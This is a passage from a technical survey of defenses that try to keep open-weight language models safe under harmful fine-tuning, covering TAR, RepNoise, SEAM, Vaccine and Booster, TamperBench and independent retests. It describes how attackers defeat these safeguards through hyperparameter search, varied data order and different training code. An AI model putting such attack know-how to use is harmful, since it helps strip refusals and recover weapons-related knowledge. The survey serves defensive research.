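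A model with a single weight $x$ shows the problem. Let the attacker's loss be $(x-1)^2$, so the model is fully harmful at $x = 1$, and let the developer release the model at $x = 0$, where the loss is 1. The gradient there is $2(x-1) = -2$. With a step size of 0.1, the attacker moves the weight to $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and the loss falls to $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$. The developer has to find a starting point from which such steps barely reduce the attacker's loss.

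Starting farther away helps only slightly. At $x = -1$ the attacker's loss is 4 instead of 1, but each step still removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so doubling the distance adds only about three steps. The developer needs a place where the attacker's loss is high and nearly flat. This simple curve has no such place, but a model with billions of weights may have many, and TAR searches for them.

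Training begins with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or the removal of some dangerous knowledge. TAR then repeats two nested loops. In the inner loop, it copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become, and in the outer loop it changes the original weights to reduce that. The full objective is

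$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where the average runs over different simulated attacks. The second loss preserves ordinary abilities by training on harmless text and keeping the hidden states on that text close to their original values.

Computing the exact gradient would mean tracing how each starting weight affects all 64 attack steps, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to them. In the one-weight example, moving the starting weight by 1 moves the attacked weight by 0.8, but TAR treats this as 1. The approximation gets worse as the simulated attack gets longer, so the evidence for the method is mainly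 experimental.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to give the attacker a high loss, the loss jumped during the first few attack steps and then fell quickly, much like starting at $-1$ in the example. They got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which trains the model to spread probability as evenly as possible over all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. The attacker's loss then stayed high and flat, and in one test of 1,000 steps it never fell below 7, even though training had simulated only 64 steps. A model with a standard unlearning safeguard recovered in fewer than 20 steps.

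### Dangerous knowledge and refusal under TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues used the entropy loss to keep Llama 3 8B from regaining specialist knowledge related to weapons. They tested it with WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, on which guessing gives 25 percent. They ran 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, and averaged the results. The next table gives accuracy in percent. LLMU, an unlearning method, was the strongest of the main rival defenses. The general test is MMLU without the related subjects.

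| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, no defense | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| WMDP, LLMU after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| WMDP, TAR before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| WMDP, TAR after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General test, no defense | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General test, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The average attack did not recover most of the dangerous knowledge. However, general accuracy fell by 10.6 points before any attack, a much larger drop than RepNoise caused. In the biosecurity test, a lower weight on the tamper-resistance loss made this drop smaller, leaving general accuracy at 62.5 percent, but accuracy on the dangerous questions then rose to 39.9 percent after attacks.

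The averages also hide some failures. TAR held up less consistently against LoRA fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates. One kind of attack raised an early version's accuracy to 58.7 percent. Adding a short version of that attack to the training simulations reduced the accuracy to 29.7 percent. Developers can therefore patch known weaknesses, but the improvement also suggests that TAR's protection depends on which attacks they simulate.

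Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their first release after finding that the harmless training data contained some dangerous material and that a bug had made the test attacks too similar to the simulated ones. The corrected models consistently resisted attacks for 500 steps, but between 500 and 1,000 steps their resistance varied with the order of the attacker's data.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. The simulated attacks trained Llama 3 on harmful replies, and the outer loop used DPO to make the attacked model still prefer refusals. The researchers then ran five real attacks with 541 harmful conversations from another dataset. Average attack success on HarmBench afterwards was 63.9 percent for TAR (61.7 percent in the paper's text), 72.5 percent for the original model, 74.5 percent for RepNoise and 84.8 percent for circuit breakers, though the RepNoise model was built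 on Llama 2.

When used for refusal, TAR gave a small improvement of 8.6 points after an attack, but it made the model less safe and less capable before any tampering. The attack success rate at release was 31.4 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for the original model, and the score on MT-Bench, the conversational test, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, since the refusal version had 100 outer steps and the knowledge versions had 750. The attacker's task is also different. Restoring missing knowledge requires teaching it to the model again, and TAR can make that training unproductive. To get compliance, an attacker only needs the model to apply its ordinary helpfulness to harmful requests, and the developer can't flatten the loss for helpful answers without damaging the model for everyone. The DPO loss isn't designed to flatten it, and Tamirisa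 and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may not face a flat loss.

### Making harmful training destructive

The knowledge-restricted TAR models also had low general accuracy after attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. RepNoise sometimes had the same effect. After harmful fine-tuning, a Qwen model defended with RepNoise answered a question about taking corn from the roadside with "corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn."

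Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, make such collapse the goal. Their method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that any update that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_{\text{gen}}$ the gradient on ordinary, harmless text. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by approximately

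$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{harm}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{gen}}$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and a small step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss. For example, take $g_{\text{harm}} = (2, 1)$ and $g_{\text{gen}} = (-2, 1)$. Their dot product is −3 and their cosine similarity is −0.6. A step of size 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 but raises the ordinary loss by about 0.3.

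SEAM trains the weights to make this cosine as negative as possible. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + 0.01\,\cos(g_{\text{harm}}, g_{\text{gen}})$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, using the same layer-by-layer approach as RepNoise. The attacker then needs more steps to reach a useful model, and each step does further damage. The second term trains the model to refuse, using replies from GPT-4o, and also keeps the first term from destabilizing the model.

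The cosine depends on gradients, so minimizing it requires second derivatives. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of these would have about 49 billion billion entries. Wang and colleagues avoid computing this table by comparing gradients at the current weights with gradients at slightly shifted ones. They prove a limit on the error of this estimate, which bears on how accurately SEAM optimizes its loss but doesn't show that the resulting model will resist an attacker.

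SEAM was applied to five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 harmless ones from Alpaca. In the reported results, defended models remain useful and trainable on harmless tasks, weak attacks leave them with very low harmfulness scores, and strong attacks make them collapse. SEAM also reportedly resists attacks better than RepNoise, TAR and Vaccine.

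If an attack succeeds only when it produces a model that is both harmful and useful, a collapsed model is a success for the defender. But an attacker who has downloaded open weights still has the original file and can try again, so self-destruction wastes the computing time spent on each failed attempt without ending the attack. The gradients also oppose each other at the released weights, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they still will after training changes those weights. The loss also doesn't directly cover training data that mixes harmful and harmless examples, as data often does in practice.

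The attack examples were new to the defended models but also came from BeaverTails, the same setup that made RepNoise look more general than it was. An honest user could also trigger the trap. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people fine-tuning a TAR model must keep restricted material out of their data or risk a poor result. The same would probably apply to someone training a SEAM model to detect hate speech or to answer a hospital's questions about poisons.

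### Safer content with fewer refusals

Most of these tests summarize safety in one number. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a September 2026 study, measures separately how often a model refuses and how harmful its replies are. It combines Vaccine and Booster, two methods applied before the attacker's fine-tuning, into VaccineBooster.

Vaccine disturbs the outputs of the attention layers by a fixed amount, in the direction that most increases the safety loss. Booster takes one simulated harmful step and compares the harmful gradient before it, $g_{\text{harm}}$, with the gradient after it, $\tilde g_{\text{harm}}$. The hybrid computes its safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ under Vaccine's disturbance and updates the weights with

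$$g = g_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,(g_{\text{harm}} - \tilde g_{\text{harm}})$$

The added term moves the weights to where a harmful training step reduces the harmful loss less. In the one-weight example, with a simulated step from 0 to 0.1, the two gradients are −2 and −1.8, and their difference pushes the weight toward 1. A weight of 1 gives the harmful model, where the harmful loss is already at its minimum and a further step can't reduce it. Booster therefore relies on the safety gradient to keep the model away from such harmful solutions.

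The researchers aligned Llama 2 7B with each method, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples and asked it ten harmful questions. OpenAI's moderation system scored the replies from 0 to 1, with lower scores for safer content. Every version refused all ten questions before this fine-tuning.

| Defense | Refusals after attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
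| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |
| VaccineBooster, repeated | 40% | 0.329 |

The hybrid produced the safest content, but Booster alone retained the most refusals. If this pattern is real, a defense can make replies less harmful without making the model refuse more often, and a study that counts only refusals could rank the defenses in the wrong order. It would also mean that combining two defenses can weaken something one of them did well alone.

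The evidence is very thin, as the researchers point out. The difference between 50 and 20 percent is five refusals versus two, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.35), and repeating the hybrid's training doubled its refusals. There was no undefended model for comparison, and no one checked whether the safer replies were coherent, so some may have scored well only because they were vague or broken. The moderation score, however, was fairly stable between the two runs. Doubling Vaccine's disturbance lowered the score further, to 0.221, with 40 percent refusals.

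Both outcomes would be worth measuring even without these ten questions, because RepNoise and SEAM can lower harmfulness scores by making harmful text incoherent, while the refusal version of TAR is meant to keep the model declining harmful requests. A company running a public assistant may want a clear refusal, but for an open-weight model it matters more whether the attacker gets usable harmful content.

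### What each defense acts on

These methods are easy to group together because they all prepare the weights for an attack, but they differ in what their training changes.

| Defense | Main target of training | Relation to harm representations |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Hidden states and predictions for harmful answers, at every layer | Acts on them directly |
| TAR for dangerous knowledge | Predictions after a simulated attack | Only its initial safeguard acts on hidden states |
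| TAR for refusal | Preference for refusals after a simulated attack | Hardens refusal |
| SEAM | Conflict between harmful and ordinary gradients | Indirect, through its layer-by-layer loss |
| Vaccine | Safe replies despite disturbed hidden states | Hardens safe replies, usually refusals |
| Booster | Gain from a simulated harmful step | Hardens safe replies, usually refusals |

None of these methods ties safety to the model's recognition of harm, the way HARC is meant to. Even RepNoise is designed to destroy the representations behind harmful answers, so its results provide little evidence about whether a safeguard built on recognition would survive later fine-tuning.

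The ablations also suggest that changing hidden states isn't enough. Without the term that makes harmful answers less likely, RepNoise scored between 0.74 and 0.77 in three attacks, no better than an undefended model. Without the noise term, it did as well as the full method in the weakest attack but reached 0.71 in the strongest. The defense also offered no resistance when the first ten layers were frozen during its training.

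In TAR's biosecurity test, the initial safeguard pushes hidden states for dangerous text toward random vectors. This alone lowered accuracy to 27.3 percent, but accuracy rose to 61.6 percent after attacks. Training with simulated attacks but no initial safeguard kept accuracy at 35.5 percent after real attacks, almost the same as the full method's 35.2 percent. The initial safeguard made the model safer at release, but nearly all of its resistance to later fine-tuning came from the simulated attacks.

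RepNoise may also depend on the refusal training it is meant to improve on. When Rosati and colleagues applied it to the Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but attacks then raised the score to as much as 0.73. Li and colleagues likewise found that a defense's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and existing safety training. Refusal training alone gave no durability in these experiments, but RepNoise worked much better on a model that already had refusal training.

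## Independent tests of defended models under fine-tuning

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM all resisted attacks that their own developers chose. Outside testers have less reason to stop once an attack has failed. In TamperBench, the broadest outside test, Hossain and colleagues applied the same attacks and measures to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. In the first version of the paper, each of the 21 models scored about 0.67 or more on StrongREJECT after at least one attack that left its general abilities largely intact.

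### The search and the usefulness limit

TamperBench includes nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as when a developer damages its safety by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and three of those come from earlier work on getting past a provider's screening. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

For each model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran an automated search with 40 trials, each using different training settings. A defense can easily resist one set of settings and fail against another. Suppose that one set in ten defeats it. A tester who tries a single set will report success nine times out of ten, but an attacker who tries 40 at random will find at least one that works with probability

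$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 0.985$$

TamperBench's search should do somewhat better than random guessing, because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose later settings.

The most harmful result may come from a model too damaged to be useful. This happened with ReFAT, a defense from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) that removes a model's refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for maximum harmfulness, one attack lowered the ReFAT model's MMLU-Pro score from 40 percent to zero. They therefore count a trial only if the model keeps at least nine tenths of its original score. If trial $i$ produces a StrongREJECT score $S_i$ and an MMLU-Pro score $U_i$, and the model started at $U_0$, the reported result is

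$$S^{*} = \max\{\,S_i : U_i \ge 0.9\,U_0\,\}$$

Defenses look worse under the search than under a single attack, but better than they would if the search had no limit. Both the search and the limit bring the result closer to what a competent attacker could get. The result also depends on the exact limit, since raising the allowed loss from 10 to 20 percent sharply increased harmfulness for three Qwen3 models and for the version of Llama 3 defended with the triplet loss. An attacker who needs help with only one task might accept a 20 percent loss.

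The scores checked against this limit are also fairly noisy, because the researchers measured MMLU-Pro on only 140 questions. A model that scores 44 percent gets about 62 of them right, and the limit allows it to lose only six. The standard error of its score is about four percentage points, almost the same as the permitted loss. Using the same questions before and after an attack removes some of this noise, but the search probably still accepted some models that had lost too much and rejected others that hadn't.

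### Six versions of Llama 3

The five defended versions started from the same refusal-trained model, which makes this the closest available comparison between ordinary refusal training and training that acts on internal representations. The next table gives each version's worst result across all attacks, the average share of harmful requests it still refused after malicious attacks, and its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. The refusal rates come from a revision of the paper that uses more harmful data in its attacks.

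| Defense | Worst-case StrongREJECT score | Refusals after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 10% | 44% |
| Triplet loss | 0.87 | 9–13% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT | above 0.77 | 9–13% | at least 40% |
| TAR | 0.67 | 38% | 16% |

(The paper reports that every model with more than a billion parameters exceeded 0.77, which can't be right for TAR if its other figures are.)

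The triplet defense achieved almost nothing against an attacker who tries everything. It did better on average, scoring 0.52 across all the malicious attacks, compared with 0.77 for the undefended model. An attacker who tried only one method would therefore probably get less from the defended model and might have to try several. That would add some work, but not much, because the search that found the successful attacks was automatic.

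Even the triplet defense's advantage may be smaller than the first version of TamperBench suggested. In one set of average scores in the revised version, the defense scores 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, a difference of 0.06, down from 0.25 in the first version. Stronger attacks probably explain some of this change, but the two versions may also have used different graders. Samuel Simko, who led the work on the triplet defense, is also an author of TamperBench, so the defense's good result in the first version isn't fully independent evidence.

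TAR is the only one of the five that clearly lowered the worst case. Its average in the revised version was also much lower, at 0.41. But the defended model was badly damaged before any attack. Some of the damage was only in formatting, because the model often wrote out an answer without the letter the test required. When another model graded the answers by meaning, the score rose to 24 percent, still far below the other versions.

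A weak model can look tamper-resistant just because it writes poor answers. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one had 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12 and 10 percent). The small model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. Poor answers can't fully explain TAR's low score, since the attacked model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests. But few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability, even if it kept those refusals.

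### What survives in a tampered model

The refusal rates show that circuit breakers, the triplet loss, latent adversarial training and ReFAT did not preserve refusal. Circuit breakers and the triplet loss were not mainly meant to, because they disrupt harmful text directly. Any benefit they had under fine-tuning must have come from making harmful answers worse. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT train the model to refuse even while its internal states are disturbed, but this extra training had no visible effect on the refusal rate after malicious fine-tuning. Stephen Casper, who helped develop latent adversarial training, says in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that the method improved the numbers but did not solve the problem as he had hoped.

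Earlier comparisons of circuit breakers with ordinary refusal training seem to conflict. In Chua and colleagues' test, circuit breakers lasted a few hundred examples longer than refusal fine-tuning. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, the circuit-broken model ended up less safe than the original Llama 3. Both results could be correct if circuit breakers slow an attack early on but make no difference by the end. TamperBench reports the most harmful model its search can find, so it would not detect a delay of a few hundred examples.

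In Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training did not measurably increase refusals after malicious attacks. The base version, which never had safety training, refused 10 percent of harmful requests after the attacks, the same share as the version with refusal training. The trained version was slightly more harmful (0.77 compared with 0.70) because it had learned to follow instructions and gave better answers.

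The order was reversed in Qwen3, where the 8-billion-parameter model with post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) averaged 0.74 and its base version 0.83. The two refused almost equally often (11 and 10 percent), so the difference was again mostly in the quality of the answers. Hossain and colleagues caution that some differences between models of this size may not be statistically significant.

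Harmless fine-tuning also tended to raise harmfulness scores, though less than malicious fine-tuning did. After harmless fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.34 and the Llama 3 8B versions averaged between 0.41 and 0.62. A defense that fails against a determined attacker might still be worthwhile if it prevented this accidental damage, but worst-case scores provide little evidence of whether it does.

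### Models and checkpoints that the tests cover

All of TamperBench's defended versions come from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models have more room to store separate safety mechanisms, but they also learn faster from few examples, so it is hard to guess whether they would do better or worse. The five defenses did not include HARC, SEAM or RepNoise, so TamperBench doesn't test the idea of tying refusal to recognition of harm, which HARC attempts most directly.

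The researchers used weights that each defense's developers had released. This is a fair way to judge what a developer offers, but it can't distinguish a weak method from an unlucky training run. It is also unclear which version of TAR they tested. TAR has separate versions for refusal and for dangerous knowledge, and Hossain and colleagues compare the model's loss of ability with a figure from the biosecurity version. If they tested that version, they judged it on a task it wasn't built for.

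The attack scores are best read as lower bounds. In a further experiment on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, giving the attacker more harmful data raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. The researchers also tested optimizers other than their default and found no improvement, so the amount of data probably matters more than the choice of optimizer.

### Defenses retrained from their published methods

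TamperBench's toolkit includes new implementations of seven defenses, which help show whether a defense works when someone other than its developers trains it. The results are mixed, and most come from a single attack without a search.

After a fine-tuning attack, Booster lowered Llama 2 7B's StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03. But 0.18 is very low for an attacked model without a defense, so the attack was weak. T-Vaccine, which applies Vaccine's method only to the layers most relevant to safety, kept Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 7 percent when a tenth of the training data was harmful, below the 15 percent its developers had reported.

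T-Vaccine cut Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from about 40 to 8 percent before any attack. CTRL, which rewrites training data into wording that is more predictable to the model, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score after an attack from 0.58 to 0.37, but it also left the model with much less general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did just as much damage, so the rewriting itself was probably not the cause.

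SDD, which is meant to make a model deteriorate under harmful training, resisted a very small harmful dataset. With somewhat larger datasets, the model lost general ability, as intended. RSN-Tune trains a small set of neurons linked to safety and is meant to preserve safety during harmless fine-tuning. It showed no benefit, even with its developers' original code.

The retrained version of TAR averaged 0.717 over five attacks from the TAR paper, compared with 0.760 for the undefended model. The released TAR model looked much stronger in the main comparison. The two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks differ, but such a large gap suggests that TAR's protection depends heavily on the training run. RepNoise had the same weakness in its developers' experiments.

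Some safeguards built against fine-tuning have also failed without any fine-tuning, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

### Repeating the developers' own experiments

An earlier study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), explains how a careful developer can overestimate a defense. It retested the released RepNoise model and TAR's biosecurity models. The study considered only fine-tuning attacks, which the developers claim both defenses resist, and mostly kept to conditions those developers had covered. These limits matter because almost any defense fails outside its stated scope.

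Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise using its developers' model, data and code. That code always presented the training examples in the same order, so each attack had only one possible outcome. They reproduced the published results, then ran each attack five times with the examples in random order. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but they came from a single run of a process whose results vary a great deal.

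The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, each exceeded 60 percent at least once. Guessing gives 25 percent and the undefended model scores about 70, so the best runs recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy that TAR had removed.

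Results also depended on seemingly minor details. Attacks on both defenses succeeded more consistently when the researchers replaced the developers' custom training program with a widely used one. Small changes to the training settings had a similar effect on TAR. The researchers found that TAR resisted attacks partly because the attacker's training was unstable, which suggests that TAR made retraining unreliable but left much of the knowledge in place.

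The dispute is partly about whether to judge a defense by its average result or its worst one. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged over attacks, and an average of 35 percent can include attacks that reach 60. They describe TAR as the first method to withstand the kind of testing they considered. Qi and colleagues argue that a security claim has to hold in the worst case, because an attacker needs only one success. They also point out that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that a common form of fine-tuning largely broke TAR, but had not emphasized this in their claims. The worst case does seem to be the right standard for something like weapons knowledge, though the average still indicates how much work the defense creates for attackers.

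Qi and colleagues suggest narrower claims, like those that manufacturers make for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. A developer could likewise state which changes to a model a defense resists and for how long. They accept that defenses such as RepNoise and TAR may make tampering harder for some attackers, and that a defense against accidental damage would be useful even if it did not stop deliberate attacks.

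### From thousands of steps to several hundred

Researchers most often measure a defense's durability by the number of training steps it withstands. TAR was first reported to resist up to 5,000 steps in tests with 28 attacks, but the corrected models reliably resisted only 500. In the review that Hossain and colleagues cite, Casper and colleagues likewise put the best result in independent tests at several hundred steps, far below what developers often report.

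Step counts measure training only roughly, because steps vary in how many examples they process and how much they change the weights. 500 steps in one study may amount to more training than 5,000 in another. Still, several hundred steps is very little for an attacker, since even the larger attack in the RepNoise experiments took less than half an hour. An attacker needs some time and skill to beat a defense again for each new model, but probably not enough to stop anyone seriously trying to misuse a model of this size.

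It is also unclear how much those few hundred steps matter. An undefended model usually loses its refusals within a handful of updates, as Llama 2 did in the work on shallow alignment. Several hundred would then be a large improvement, perhaps fiftyfold, but the attack would still take little compute. The same ratio might make attacking a much larger model meaningfully expensive, because each step costs more.

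### Lost refusals and regained knowledge

TamperBench measures whether a model agrees to harmful requests and gives good answers. WMDP measures whether it can pick the right answer to specialist questions, which doesn't require agreeing to a harmful request. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in TAR's biosecurity models. The next table gives results from Qi and colleagues before any attack. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI show the percentage of general harmful requests that each model answered. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to an older model, GPT-2, and is used here to show how garbled each model's answers were to 100 harmless biology questions.

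| | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR release | Corrected TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful answers | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Training the model with TAR to withhold biosecurity knowledge made it more willing to answer other harmful requests. The long training probably eroded the model's original refusals, as harmless fine-tuning often does. A developer who looked only at WMDP scores would have missed both this and the near-total loss of mathematical ability. Scores on MMLU, the general test in the TAR paper, fell much less.

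The first release had not lost its biosecurity knowledge either. It scored close to 25 percent when the researchers used WMDP's standard format, which requires the model's first token to be the letter of an answer. When they asked the same questions in Llama's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full replies, accuracy was above 45 percent. So part of the apparent loss of knowledge was a failure to answer in the standard format.

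The corrected release did not have this problem, but it often gave nonsensical replies even to innocent questions like "What is microbiology?" It seems to have suppressed biology in general. Neither release shows that TAR can remove dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest of a subject. TAR's initial safeguard, which disrupts hidden states much as circuit breakers do, failed under attack when the developers tested it alone. Disrupting a model's representation of a subject apparently makes the knowledge temporarily hard to use but leaves enough of it for fine-tuning to recover.

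*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the safeguard much earlier, by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The paper presents this as a way to make open-weight models resistant to tampering, and the basic reasoning is sound. If a model never learned something, an attacker can't recover it with a few examples of compliance. The attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more data and expertise.

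Filtering can protect only against harms that depend on specialist knowledge. Writing a scam message or a threat requires only ordinary language skills, which no developer could filter out. For such requests, a defense can only target the model's willingness to comply, and every defense in TamperBench did poorly at this. Hossain and colleagues did not include methods based on missing knowledge in their comparison, although their toolkit can test them.

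The approach may also conflict with safeguards that rely on recognizing harm. A model with very little knowledge of pathogens could be worse at distinguishing dangerous questions about them from ordinary ones, and a monitor that reads its hidden states would then have less information for detecting harm.
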